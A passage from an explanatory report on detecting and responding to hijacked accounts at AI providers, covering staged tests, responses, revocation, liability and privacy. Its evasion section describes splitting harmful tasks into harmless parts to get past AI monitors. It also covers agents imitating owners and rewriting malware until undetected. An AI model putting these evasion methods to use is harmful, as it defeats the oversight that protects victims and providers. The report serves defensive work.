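A provider can avoid relying on victims by staging takeovers. With a customer's permission, a test team uses a copy of one of the customer's keys and behaves like an intruder, without telling the analysts on duty. Some tests could imitate a resale proxy, and others could run a slow, quiet job from an unfamiliar server. The provider knows which account was involved and when the test began, so it can measure recall and time to detection.

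If the provider catches 40 of 50 staged takeovers, its estimated recall is 80%, but the true figure for that kind of attack could reasonably be from 67% to 89%. The result also applies only to attacks the team thought of. Customers who volunteer may be unusually careful about security, which could make their normal use more regular and an intruder easier to spot. After the test, the provider should remove the staged traffic from the customer's baseline so that similar traffic doesn't start to look normal.

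Random audits can find kinds of takeover that nobody thought to stage. The provider investigates a random sample of accounts that the detector hasn't flagged, preferably by asking the owners to confirm recent activity. But takeovers are so rare that even a large audit may find none. If the provider audits 3,000 accounts and finds no intruders, the base rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 hijacked organizations in a million, ten times the number in the invented example.

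Auditing accounts that score just below the threshold is more efficient. Suppose 10,000 accounts are in that range, and an audit of 500 finds two takeovers. The best estimate is that 40 of the 10,000 are hijacked, though with only two cases the real number could be from about 5 to 145. The provider still needs to audit some accounts with very low scores, since a skilled intruder may be using one of them.

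### Time to detection

Recall alone doesn't show how much harm a detector prevents. METR's intruders used nearly $29,000 worth of model access a day for three weeks. A detector that stopped them after an hour would have limited the loss to about $1,200, but one that caught them on the last day would have counted equally toward recall.

A provider should measure recall, the share of intruders it catches, within fixed periods such as an hour, a day and a week. An average time to detection is misleading because it leaves out uncaught intruders. A provider that catches only the most obvious intruders, all within minutes, would have a very short average.

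The start of the intrusion can also be uncertain. The provider has to work back through its records to find the intruder's first request, which may look just like one of the owner's. If the records cover only 30 days, a six-month intrusion will appear to have lasted one month.

### What AI providers disclose

Banks publish many favourable figures that don't help answer these questions. Ciobanu (2026) notes that the company behind the American payment service Zelle says 99.95% of transactions have no reported fraud, and that the British bank Monzo says it prevented 2.9 times as much fraud by value in 2025 as the year before. Neither figure shows that the company has become better at stopping fraud, even if it is accurate. In the invented example, 99.99% of organizations aren't hijacked even if the provider has no detector.

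AI providers appear to publish less about account takeover than banks do. Most of the public information covers individual cases, and the figures closest to an error rate measure something else.

| Figure | What is public |
|---|---|
| Base rate | No estimate from a major provider; Okta's count of stolen sessions covers infected machines, not customers |
| Recall, false-positive rate and precision | Apparently nothing for hijacked accounts; Reflection AI has published error rates for a classifier of harmful work |
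| Share of activity flagged | Anthropic says its safeguards pass under 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions to a weaker model, but this covers all risky requests |
| Time to detection | Durations for a few of Anthropic's cases, such as a month and three weeks, but no overall figures |
| Cost | Google gives the cost of some large incidents, but not the number of incidents or victims |

Providers have some good reasons for secrecy. An intruder who knew the spending threshold could stay just below it, and a high base rate would embarrass the provider even if careless customers had leaked most of the keys. Capital One also withheld its base rate. But a provider could publish the share of staged takeovers it caught within an hour and the number of customers it suspended by mistake without revealing its signals or threshold.

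## Responding to a suspected takeover

A provider usually has to act before it knows whether an account has been hijacked. Waiting until it is sure lets an intruder keep using the account, but suspending every suspicious account mostly shuts down honest businesses. The provider therefore needs intermediate responses, and the early ones should be easy to undo.

### Responses from mildest to harshest

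The probabilities below are illustrative and start from the invented costs used earlier to set the alarm threshold.

| Response | Effect on an intruder | Cost to an innocent customer | Probability of an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and watch | None yet | None | Under 0.05% |
| Slow the account | Limits spending and bulk attacks | Slow service during a genuine burst | From 0.05% |
| Block new keys and higher limits | Prevents wider access | An administrator has to wait | From 0.5% |
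| Ask for a step-up check | Stops anyone who can't pass it | An interruption, or a lockout | From 1% |
| Revoke one credential | Ends all use of that credential | One program stops | From 5% |
| Suspend the organization | Ends all use of the account | Every program stops | From 9%, if the intruder may hold other credentials |

Slowing an account works best if the provider bases the limit on the customer's past usage. For the Mexican company with the $82,314 bill, a cap of ten times its normal spending would have held the two-day total to about $120. The same rule probably wouldn't have helped a heavy user such as METR.

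When Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, finds an access key exposed in public, it restricts the key rather than revoking it. Its quarantine policy blocks certain actions, such as some that could create new resources, but leaves the key working so that the customer's systems keep running. Clark (2024) reports in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* that AWS added about 29 blocked actions in October 2024, including five on its AI service Bedrock that intruders had been using. Quarantine suits a key with many uses, but if a customer uses a key only to call a model, blocking those calls has the same effect as revoking it.

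The provider should also prefer to revoke access in a way that can be reversed while the alarm may still be false. According to AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys*, a customer can deactivate a long-term Bedrock key and reactivate it later, or delete it permanently.

Whether to suspend the whole organization depends on what access the intruder has, as well as how likely it is that there is one. If an intruder has copied one key, revoking that key is enough, but an intruder with an administrator's login can create another key a minute after the first is revoked, and suspension may be the only quick way to stop them.

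### Why a victim's account needs different treatment

When a provider concludes that a customer is malicious, it can ban the account without warning or concern for the customer's unfinished work. Banning a hijacked account this way punishes the victim. The payroll company in the earlier example would lose its help program because a thief had used its key to scan foreign networks.

The contracts allow providers to make this mistake because they permit suspension even when the account owner has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to suspend a user's access at any time without notice. A clause from its business terms, in a copy published by ConductAtlas, allows suspension if Anthropic reasonably believes its services are at risk or under attack.

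The owner may also hold evidence that the provider can't get, such as server logs that show how the thief copied a key. In *Session Hijacked, Bank Account Drained*, cyborghound describes discovering in April 2026 that someone had hijacked their Claude account and used it to buy $341.12 worth of gift subscriptions. Before locking the account, cyborghound saved the billing history and the logs of a MacBook, which showed that the computer had been closed during the purchases. If the provider had banned the account first, cyborghound might have lost access to the billing history.

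A malicious customer can claim to be a victim. The claim is less convincing if the harmful requests came from the customer's usual network and software, although malware on the customer's own machine would produce the same pattern. Until the provider knows whether the customer is malicious or a victim, it can disable the suspicious credential, preserve the records and leave the owner able to reach billing and support, which is reasonable in either case.

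### How well step-up checks work on people

The best evidence on step-up checks comes from a Google study, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019). It covered fourteen kinds of challenge, using more than 350,000 hijacking attempts and 1.2 million challenges shown mostly to legitimate users. The attempts came from bots, phishers (who trick people into giving up their passwords) and attackers pursuing particular victims. The table gives the results for five of the challenges.

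| Challenge | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped | Passed by users on an unfamiliar device and network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 99% | 90% | 38% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 96% | 76% | 62% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 92% | Too few cases | 5% |
| Give the phone number on file | 26% | 50% (small sample) | 65% |
| Name the last login location | 10% | Too few cases | 77% |

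The checks that stopped the most intruders also tended to stop the most honest users. Overall, only 47.8% of challenged logins succeeded in the same session, compared with 89.5% of password-only logins. Within a week, 97.3% of the challenged users had got in. Hijackers probably accounted for a few of the failures, so the results for real owners may be slightly better. People may still prefer these challenges to constant checks. *Verify It's You*, a study of 65 participants by Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, found that users considered risk-based checks easier to use than equivalent two-factor logins.

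These results apply to intruders who had a password and still needed to log in. A thief with a stolen session token doesn't need to log in, so the provider has to require the check later, for example before allowing a purchase or a new credential. A phone prompt might have stopped De Swardt's intruder from creating OAuth tokens for Claude Code. According to cyborghound, the gift purchases took two minutes and triggered no extra check.

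A code sent by email is a poor defense against infostealers. Most of the infected machines in Okta's sample also held Google logins, so a thief who stole an AI session from one of them might also be able to read the owner's email.

Passing one check shouldn't clear a user permanently. Doerfler and colleagues note that Google's system didn't challenge a phisher again after one successful login. An AI provider could repeat the check whenever the user attempts something that would give an intruder more access.

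### When a program is using the key

A program can't answer a challenge that requires tapping "Yes" on a phone. If the provider sends one to the accounting firm's invoice program at 3 a.m., the program gets an error, perhaps retries a few times, and stops. Including a code in the reply wouldn't help, because a thief using the key would receive it too.

The provider can ask an administrator instead, through a separate channel such as a phone prompt or a call. It should use contact details that predate the suspicious activity, since an intruder with an administrator's login could have changed them. It should ask a specific question, such as "Did you start using the invoice key from a rented server in Frankfurt at 10:40 p.m.?" Doerfler and colleagues think phone prompts beat text messages partly because the prompts showed the device and location of the person trying to log in.

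AWS sends notices about exposed keys through its dashboard, by email to the customer's security contact and in an automatically opened support case. The notice identifies the key, the time and, if known, where the key was exposed. Using several channels also helps the owner tell a real warning from a phishing email. The provider has to decide in advance what to do if nobody answers, because many small companies have nobody on duty at night.

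Another option is to reissue the key. The administrator passes a strong login check, creates a new key and installs it, and then the provider disables the old one. If both keys work for a while, the firm's program keeps running, but the thief also keeps access. The provider can prevent most of that access by accepting the old key only from the servers the firm was using before the alarm. This fails if the intruder is on one of those servers.

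The provider can also leave the key working but refuse requests that include risky tools. The invoice program never gives the model a command line, so blocking requests that include one wouldn't affect the firm. An intruder could give a command-line tool an innocent name such as "lookup", so allowing only the exact tools in the firm's past requests is safer. Restricting tools protects other people's computers from attack but does little against an intruder who resells access, because the buyers may only want text.

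### What Anthropic did in August 2026

Anthropic signed out the stolen Claude sessions, refunded charges, and removed saved payment cards from the affected accounts. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* that the company also warned users it might sign them out again if it saw more misuse. Existing subscriptions continued to the end of the billing period, according to Paganini.

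Removing the cards mattered because a thief could spend more than the subscription's allowance. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) explains that a subscriber can prepay for extra usage and turn on an automatic reload, which buys more credit when the balance runs low. If both features are on, a thief can trigger further purchases just by using the account.

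Signing users out and removing their saved cards was a sensible middle response. The owners kept their accounts, and an innocent user signed out by mistake would have needed only a few minutes to log in and re-enter a card. The response was incomplete, as Anthropic told the users, because malware still on the computer could copy the next login session too. Anthropic advised them to remove the malware first, then secure their email account, and only then add the card again.

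A forced sign-out works less well for API customers than for subscribers, who can just log in again. When an API key stops working, somebody has to install a new one in the program that uses it.

### Revoking everything that came from the stolen credential

An intruder can use one stolen credential to create others. Suppose a thief copies an administrator's browser session:

```
administrator's browser session (stolen)
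  |-- OAuth token for a coding agent, valid for a year
  |-- new API key, no expiry date
  +-- new federation rule
        +-- access tokens, one hour each, renewed by the thief
```

If the provider ends only the browser session, the thief keeps the year-long token and the new key, and can still get fresh access tokens. If it revokes only the new key, the thief can use the browser session to create another. The provider has to follow the links between credentials in both directions and revoke every credential it finds.

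The sign-out buttons available to account owners may not end all of a thief's access. Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?* says that the account-wide button covers browsers, mobile devices and desktop applications, while the owner removes Claude Code tokens one at a time on a different settings page. This suggests that tokens already issued survive the sign-out, though Anthropic doesn't say so directly. The article also says that a web session lasts 28 days and that activity renews it, so a stolen session may never expire if the thief keeps using it.

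cyborghound cites a bug report from a user, not a statement from Anthropic, in which Claude tokens still worked three to four days after their owner had logged out of all sessions. The August sign-outs may have done more than logging out of all sessions does, since eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic also revoked stolen tokens.

OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* states that the active sessions feature doesn't show or manage connected apps or sessions in the command-line version of Codex. A full logout can take up to 30 minutes. OpenAI's *How can I report fraud or suspicious activity?* lists replacing an API key as a separate step from logging out.

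A service can deliberately leave outside apps connected when a user signs out of all devices. In *Sign Me Out From All Devices does not revoke OAuth access token*, Zoom user vuzix_greg found that this happened after an account-wide sign-out, and a reply on Zoom's forum called it expected behavior. It is convenient for someone who left a hotel computer logged in and doesn't want to reconnect every app. After an account is hijacked, however, the owner needs a second button that cancels all access, including access by outside apps.

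To cancel a stolen credential along with any credentials created from it, the provider has to record which credential created each new one. Without that record, it can cancel every credential issued since the earliest possible time of the theft. For a role's temporary credentials, AWS lets the customer add a rule that refuses any credential issued before a chosen time. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that the rule applies to all users of the role, so legitimate users have to log in again too.

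Temporary credentials can also outlast the login that produced them. They last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, they cannot be revoked once issued, but AWS checks their permissions at every request, so removing those permissions has the same effect as revoking the credentials.

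A server that accepts a signed token without looking anything up may keep accepting it until it expires, even if it has been revoked. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* points out that programs use longer-lived refresh tokens to get these short-lived tokens, and that malware can steal refresh tokens too. Waiting an hour for the short-lived token to expire won't lock out a thief who can get another.

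### Who pays for the stolen use

The law usually makes a bank bear most of the loss from an unauthorized payment. In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive requires the bank to refund the customer by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. The customer generally bears at most €50, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss to $50 if they report a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft. The limit then rises to $500, and a consumer who leaves a fraudulent transfer on a statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose more. Regulation Z limits liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50.

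AI customers have no comparable limit on what an intruder can add to their bill. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all activity under their accounts and rule out refunds unless the terms or the law require them. Business agreements from OpenAI and Anthropic also make the customer responsible for activity under its account. Unit 42 reports that victims have very little recourse and that the cost can bankrupt a small business.

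Providers give refunds in some cases, as Anthropic did in August. According to OpenAI's *Unrecognized ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges*, the company must validate that a charge was unauthorized before refunding it, and the customer must secure a compromised account. OpenAI doesn't give a separate refund while the customer is disputing the charge with a bank.

Banking law may help the owner recover the money when an intruder buys something with a saved card, but refunds can be slow. Eleven days after opening a case with Anthropic, cyborghound was still waiting for both the company and the bank. Charges for metered API use are harder to dispute because the owner agreed to let the provider charge the card for usage. The bank may therefore treat them as authorized, even though a thief used the account.

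The rules on who pays for stolen usage affect how much the owner and the provider each gain from detecting it. Suppose an intruder uses $50,000 worth of a model that costs the provider $20,000 to run. If the owner pays the bill, the provider makes $30,000 from the theft. If the provider refunds everything, it loses $20,000. A bank that has to refund its customers always faces a similar loss. An AI provider selling flat-rate subscriptions is in nearly the same position, because the thief uses computing capacity without increasing the bill. Providers have the weakest financial incentive to detect theft on metered API accounts, where the largest bills occur, though they also want to avoid angry customers and attacks run on their models.

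Under the current terms, API customers have the stronger reason to look for theft but see much less of the evidence. They know their own plans, while the provider sees the addresses, the client software and the other stolen keys used from the same server. If the provider had to pay for everything, customers would have less reason to guard their keys or set spending limits. The provider would also be likely to suspend accounts more readily, and honest customers would bear the losses from the extra false alarms unless it compensated them for those too. A fairer rule might cap the loss of a customer who sets a spending limit and reports a theft promptly.

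### One alarm from start to finish

This invented timeline returns to the accounting firm whose key turned up at a rented server, and uses the probabilities from that example.

| Time | What the provider learns | Probability of an intruder | Response |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 22:40 | A one-token request uses the firm's key from an unfamiliar server | 0.2% | Log it and limit the key to the firm's usual peak rate |
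| 22:46 | Longer requests follow, from new client software at an odd hour | 0.9% | Block new keys and higher limits; send the administrator a phone prompt and an email |
| 22:58 | Keys from a dental clinic and a game studio appear at the same server | 73% | Accept the key only from the firm's usual server; save the logs |
| 07:50 | The administrator replies that the firm has never rented that server | Almost 100% | Start replacing the key |
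| 08:20 | The new key is working | Almost 100% | Revoke the old key and look for credentials created with the administrator's login |

At 73%, the provider could justify revoking the key immediately. But the invoice program is still running normally on its old server, so the provider restricts the key instead, which shuts out the thief without stopping the firm's work. It doesn't suspend the organization because it has no sign that the thief has anything except this key.

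If the server had belonged to the firm's new web agency, the administrator would have confirmed this at 07:50 and the agency would have lost one night of testing. The provider also contacts the dental clinic and the game studio that night, without telling any of the three who the others are.

In the morning, the provider searches the key's history and finds another one-token request, sent nine days earlier from a different unfamiliar address. The firm checks its records for that week and finds that a contractor had put a settings file containing the key on a public file-sharing site. The contractor takes down the file, and the provider refunds $11 and removes the thief's requests from the firm's baseline. The provider records a time to detection of nine days, because the thief first used the key in that earlier test.

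## How intruders avoid detection and which signals remain

An intruder who understands how providers look for hijacked accounts can hide some of the signs, but rarely all of them. Hiding them usually takes time or money, or means using the service less. The table compares five kinds of evasion with the detection methods covered so far.

| Evasion | Leak checks, decoys and binding | Customer's baseline | Links between accounts | Work requested |
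|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearing to come from the owner's network or device | Cryptographic binding still works | Loses network and device; keeps volume and timing | Weaker if every key gets its own address | Unaffected |
| Keeping volume within the owner's normal range | Unaffected | Loses volume; keeps network and client software | Unaffected | Unaffected, though there is less to read |
| Spreading work over many credentials | More chances to catch the intruder with a decoy | Sees only a small change on each account | More accounts to link | Sees only part of the work on each account |
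| Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts | Unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Needed if the parts run on different accounts | Checks of single requests fail; unfamiliar work still shows |
| Working from inside the owner's machine or agent | Binding fails | Loses network and device; keeps volume | Mostly lost | Often the best evidence left |

### Appearing to come from the owner's network or device

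Buyers of stolen sessions can use software that hides their real location, according to Okta. This can defeat checks for "impossible travel", such as a login from Sydney an hour after one from Milan. But intruders need to know roughly where the account's owner is, which a leaked key may not reveal. They also need a separate IP address for each victim, because reusing one would link the accounts.

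Intruders may gain little by appearing to be in the account holder's country. In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) tested a fraud detector called Banksealer on transfers from a large Italian bank. The bank had no known frauds to test with, so its staff helped design realistic ones. When the money went to a domestic account, Banksealer caught 90% of the frauds sent from a foreign address and 91% of those sent from a domestic one. These figures cover customers with enough history for a good baseline.

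An AI provider can check the exact network and client software a request comes from, as well as the country, and whether the account owner's usual traffic has stopped.

### Keeping volume within the owner's normal range

Suppose a provider could limit an intruder to 10% of each owner's daily volume. If each owner sends V requests a day, an intruder with n hijacked accounts can send at most 0.1 × V × n requests a day. The example below uses two invented numbers, 2,000 requests a day from each owner and a price of one cent per request.

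| Stolen accounts | Intruder's requests per day | Value per day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 200 | $2 |
| 100 | 20,000 | $200 |

A resale business would struggle with this limit. An operator held to 200 calls per account would need 2,500 accounts to match the resale proxy Jet Night's 500,000 calls in a day. If the operator sold access at 70% off, 100 accounts would bring in only $60 a day. The operator would also have to keep replacing accounts as their owners noticed the theft.

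A small espionage job might need only 3,000 requests to find a weakness in one organization's website and sort through the stolen files. At 200 requests a day per account, one account could finish in 15 days and 100 accounts in under four hours. A spy may need only one good result and can then stop, unlike a reseller, whose income depends on how many requests get through.

A percentage limit also allows much more stolen use on large accounts. If the owner spends $100,000 a day, an intruder could spend $10,000 a day within the limit, 50 times what the 100 small accounts provide together. An intruder who can choose between stolen keys therefore has good reason to pick a heavy user's.

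Enforcing the limit is difficult because honest use varies. Suppose an owner's daily volume is normally distributed around a steady average, with a standard deviation of 20% of that average, and each day is independent of the others. Volume would then be more than 10% above average on about 31% of honest days. A 30-day average would be that high only about 0.3% of the time, but a provider with a million such customers would still get about 3,000 false alarms a month. The 15-day espionage job could also end before the 30-day average revealed it.

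The Banksealer study tested a fraud detector against a simulated thief who knew how it worked, had the victim's history and calculated the most profitable transfers that would not trigger an alarm. The part of the detector that tracked total spending and the number of transfers performed worst, because the thief had designed the frauds to stay within its limits.

The thief could hide better by stealing less. In one version, the thief sent only about 100 of some 10,000 planned frauds, which cut the amount stolen about a hundredfold. Among customers with enough history, analysts who reviewed the riskiest 1% of transfers caught about a fifth of these frauds. Reviewing the riskiest 5% caught all of them, but also wrongly flagged about 6% of legitimate transfers. The other signals could therefore still help detect the fraud if the bank had the capacity to review enough transfers.

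### Spreading work over many credentials

Intruders can make each account look more normal by spreading the work across many accounts, as resale proxies do when they rotate keys. But they then have to find, test and replace many credentials.

Intruders who test exposed keys risk detection if some of the keys are decoys. If 1 in 50 were a decoy, an intruder who tested 100 keys would have about an 87% chance of using at least one, which would give the provider an address and a time to compare with other accounts. The 1 in 50 figure is invented and probably much too high for public code today, but a provider could raise the real share by planting more decoys.

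The intruder could use a different address for every key, which would remove the easiest way to link the keys. The provider would then probably need several weaker links before acting, such as shared client software, similar timing or requests that form parts of the same job.

### Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts

An intruder can split a task so that no single request looks harmful. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful agent tasks into three to nine parts each, with an average of six. The aim was to keep the technique and the details that made it harmful in separate parts. In an example from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), the dangerous purpose appears only after a supervising program joins the pieces.

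Dividing a task into parts takes extra work. The attacker in the study by Sun and colleagues needs a separate AI model to divide the task and combine the answers, though that model can't complete the task alone. Intruders without such a model have to do the planning themselves. Either way, a mistake in one part can spoil the final result.

The provider can respond by looking at what a user has collected over time. *Magnet* (2026) does this by treating the combined results of separate sessions as evidence, even when each session looks harmless.

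Splitting a harmful task into smaller requests hides the harm better than it hides the change in how the account is used. Suppose an intruder uses a payroll company's API key to attack a network and divides the job into six ordinary programming questions. A classifier that looks for harm may pass all six, but they would still stand out from the company's usual questions about payslips.

### Working from inside the owner's own machine or agent

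Binding doesn't stop an intruder who controls the owner's machine. Banks have the same problem when malware diverts a customer's own transfer. Banksealer caught only 45% of such frauds when the money went to a domestic account, about half its rate for thieves who used their own machines. Part of the drop comes from the malware taking over a transfer the customer was already making, and not only from its use of the customer's computer.

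When the diverted money went to a foreign account, Banksealer caught 81%. The recipient was therefore a valuable signal when the device showed no sign of fraud, but an AI provider has no recipient to check.

When an intruder works through the victim's own machine, the provider can still see how much the account is used and for what tasks. The owner may also notice a strange process on the server or requests made when nobody was using the computer. This method is slower for the intruder, who has to break into each victim's machine, avoid its security software and stop when the machine is off. It is better suited to someone who wants one organization's data than to a reseller who needs thousands of accounts.

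If the intruder controls only the owner's agent, the agent's permissions also limit the intruder. A support agent that can look up orders but has no command line is a poor tool for scanning networks. The provider can also look for actions the agent doesn't usually take.

### What happened when researchers attacked bank detectors

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues simulated a thief who builds a substitute for the bank's detector and tests each fraud on it first. The thief had no inside knowledge of the real detector but had an old dataset from the same bank. The thief also had the victim's transactions for the past month, 18 on average, which malware or a stolen login could provide, and could choose the amount and time of each transfer.

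The researchers tried three strategies, ranging from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000. The table gives the results for four of the six detectors. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, while logistic regression is a much simpler statistical model.

| Detector | Submitted frauds that passed | Victims for whom the bank detected the attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 60–63% | 68–93% |
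| Neural network | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Banksealer, with the bank's own settings | 75–95% | 6–26% |
| Logistic regression | 98–100% | 0–5% |

With the random forest, the bank missed most fraudulent transfers but still detected most attacks, because a thief who makes many transfers has to get away with all of them. It detected 93% of the attacks that used many small transfers, compared with 68% of those that used a few large ones.

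A thief with the bank's training data, or with knowledge of which features its detector used, did about as well as one with neither. Thieves with a complete copy of the detector got every fraud they submitted past it, but in some tests had to abandon 78% of the frauds they had planned.

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues studied thieves who keep stealing for eight weeks while the bank retrains its detector on recent transactions. Any fraud the bank misses enters the training data as a legitimate payment, much as an intruder's requests can become part of a customer's baseline. Against thieves with limited knowledge, the detectors protected 53% to 91% of victims, and the median time to detection ranged from about 3 to 16 days. The thieves' weekly takings grew by an average of 21% to 128%, depending on the detector and strategy.

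These thieves also had to be selective. Their own substitute detector rejected roughly nine of every ten frauds they considered.

Paladini and colleagues then tested a defence in which the bank alters genuine transactions to create artificial frauds, finds the ones its detector misses, and retrains the detector with those labelled as fraud. This almost completely stopped thieves with limited knowledge when the detector was of a type called XGBoost. It also helped most other types of detector, though one sometimes did worse.

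False alarms rose by between 13% and 83%. Filtering unusual examples out of the training data did not significantly improve the results, which makes sense because the thieves had designed their frauds to look ordinary.

Which signals a detector uses can matter as much as how it learns. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, compared attackers who could change any feature with attackers who could change only those a real criminal might control. On an online payments dataset, the restriction cut the average number of successful, valid attacks from 93.7 to 4.3. On a loan dataset, the number rose from 2,071 to 2,832. The researchers attribute this to the loan detector's reliance on details that borrowers can change.

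Training on simulated attacks was again the best defence for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Cutting extreme values back to a normal range did not reliably help.

### How far the bank results apply to AI accounts

The percentages are a poor forecast for AI providers. Carminati and colleagues made about 1% of the transactions fraudulent and let the bank flag 1% of all transactions. An AI provider with a much lower rate of misuse would need a stricter threshold for flagging activity, so more intruders would probably get through. On the other hand, the thief practiced on data from the same bank, and few intruders have a comparable record of AI customers' requests.

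A bank thief also has an easier job than an AI intruder, because any transfer that reaches the right account is a success and the thief can choose its amount and timing. An AI intruder needs particular work done, and imitating the payroll company's requests perfectly would produce only answers about payslips.

The result about signals that the attacker can't change is the most likely to apply. An AI intruder controls the pace, hour and text of the requests and the name of the client software, but can't easily change how long the owner has used a particular server, whether the owner's program is still running there, or what other customers' keys have done at the same address. A detector that depends mainly on request counts and client names should be easier to evade than one that also uses these facts.

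### Can an AI agent imitate the owner cheaply?

Imitating an account owner's habits used to take patience, but an AI agent could read the owner's past requests, work out their usual hours and topics, and schedule the intruder's work to match. The hacktivist GTG-50029 already had software that mixed unauthorized requests with the account owners' traffic.

Anthropic also describes a case where AI made another kind of evasion easier. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected.

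Intruders can test malware against security software on their own computers as often as they like, but they can't test as easily against an AI provider's detector, which runs on the provider's servers. Each test uses a stolen account, which the intruder may lose. The provider may also not react for days, so the intruder can't tell whether a test passed or an analyst is still watching.

The other difficulty is that an intruder with only an API key generally can't see what the owner has sent. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much missing history matters in card fraud. Its simulated thief imitated genuine transactions to get past a random forest detector. The table shows how often this worked with the best and worst of four imitation methods.

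| What the thief lacks | Frauds that passed |
|---|---:|
| Nothing; the thief controls every feature | 66–86% |
| The cardholder's history | 56–66% |
| The histories of both the cardholder and the payment terminal | 23–26% |

The data were synthetic, and half the transactions were fraudulent, so the drop is more informative than the percentages. The payment terminal's history is similar to an AI provider's records of what other customers have done from the same server. An intruder is unlikely to have those records even after reading everything on the victim's computer.

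Lunghi and colleagues also tested a thief who learns from each accepted or rejected fraud. When the thief had neither history, the success rate against the random forest was 24% over the first 300 attempts and only 28% over 4,000. Against a neural network, it was about 80% over the first 300 attempts and 97% over 4,000. So a thief's lack of history protects a bank only if the detector uses that history well. Few intruders could keep going through hundreds of failed attempts with stolen AI accounts, but a large reseller might.

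The argument that intruders lack the owner's history is also much weaker for some kinds of theft. A stolen chat session usually gives the intruder access to the owner's past conversations. An intruder on the owner's server may find the instructions, logs and schedule of the program that uses the AI service. In these cases, an AI agent probably does make it easy to imitate the owner, at least in timing, pace and writing style. An intruder who has only a key found in public code still knows far less about the owner than the provider does.

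An intruder can also choose a victim whose usual activity already resembles their own, so they don't have to imitate anyone. Someone writing attack code will look fairly normal on the account of a software company whose developers use coding agents all day. Public code often shows what kind of project a leaked key belongs to, so an AI agent could sort a large collection of keys by their owners' likely work without seeing any past requests.

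## What the monitoring costs in privacy

A provider that looks for hijacked accounts has to monitor honest customers too, because it doesn't know in advance which accounts an intruder will use. How much privacy customers and others lose depends on which signals the provider uses. Checking whether a key has leaked reveals almost nothing about anyone, but storing the requests made with that key can expose information about people who have never heard of the provider.

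### The signals, from least to most revealing

Suppose the payroll company from the earlier example has 500 clients with 40 employees each. If the provider stores the text of the company's requests, it may end up with the payslips of some of those 20,000 people. They have no account with the provider, and most probably don't know that an AI model answers their questions.

| Signal | Who is exposed | How long it stays useful | What the provider misses without it |
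|---|---|---|---|
| Credential status, such as whether a key has leaked and which login created it | The owner, very slightly | The life of the credential, plus time to investigate | Known leaks, decoy alarms and keys created from a stolen login |
| Network and volume data | Employees, through their rough location and hours; the owner, through its growth | Several months | Most loud use and most links between accounts |
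| Device fingerprints | Employees, whom a fingerprint can follow between accounts and between work and home | A few months, or until the device changes | Some stolen chat sessions, but very few stolen API keys |
| Behavioural profiles, such as typing rhythm | Employees, perhaps including signs of illness or disability | Months, with regular updates | Some stolen chat sessions, but no programs |
| Text of the work | The owner, its employees and its own customers | No storage for a check of one request; a month or more for a comparison with past work | Quiet intruders, especially on the owner's own machine |

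Even the mildest check, searching a batch of infostealer logs for stolen credentials, gives the provider access to passwords and browsing data from thousands of people who aren't its customers. The provider should extract only the strings that look like its own credentials and delete the rest.

Device fingerprints and typing rhythm contribute very little when the account is used through an API key, because programs don't use a browser or type. The provider can therefore skip two of the more intrusive signals for much of its business traffic. It is harder to decide whether to store the text of the exchanges as well as network and volume data.

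A provider could start reading a customer's requests only after a simpler signal raises suspicion. But it can't compare those requests with the customer's earlier work unless it already kept some record of that work. Because it has to keep these records before it suspects anyone, most of the loss of privacy falls on customers whom nobody suspects. The provider can reduce that loss by keeping only the names of the tools a program uses, a hash of its fixed instructions and a one-line description of its usual tasks. It could then notice that a payroll program has started scanning foreign networks without having stored any payslips.

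False alarms cost money and also reduce customers' privacy. In the earlier example with a 0.1% false-positive rate, if staff read some of every flagged organization's work, they would read work from about 1,000 honest businesses to find 80 thefts.

### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of information about identifiable people. The natural basis for detecting intruders is Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the affected person's interests or rights outweigh it. Recital 47 recognizes fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, and Recital 49 recognizes network security, including stopping unauthorized access. Both cover only processing that is strictly necessary.

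A leak check should pass that test easily. Keeping every customer's text for a month is harder to defend, especially if tying keys to customers' machines would stop many of the same thefts. Article 5(1)(e) also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Under Article 21, a person can object to processing based on a legitimate interest, and the provider then needs compelling grounds to continue.

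Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind Europe's cookie banners, requires consent before a company stores information on a user's device or reads information from it. European regulators concluded in 2014 that this applies to device fingerprinting. A company can't rely on a legitimate interest under the GDPR instead of getting this consent.

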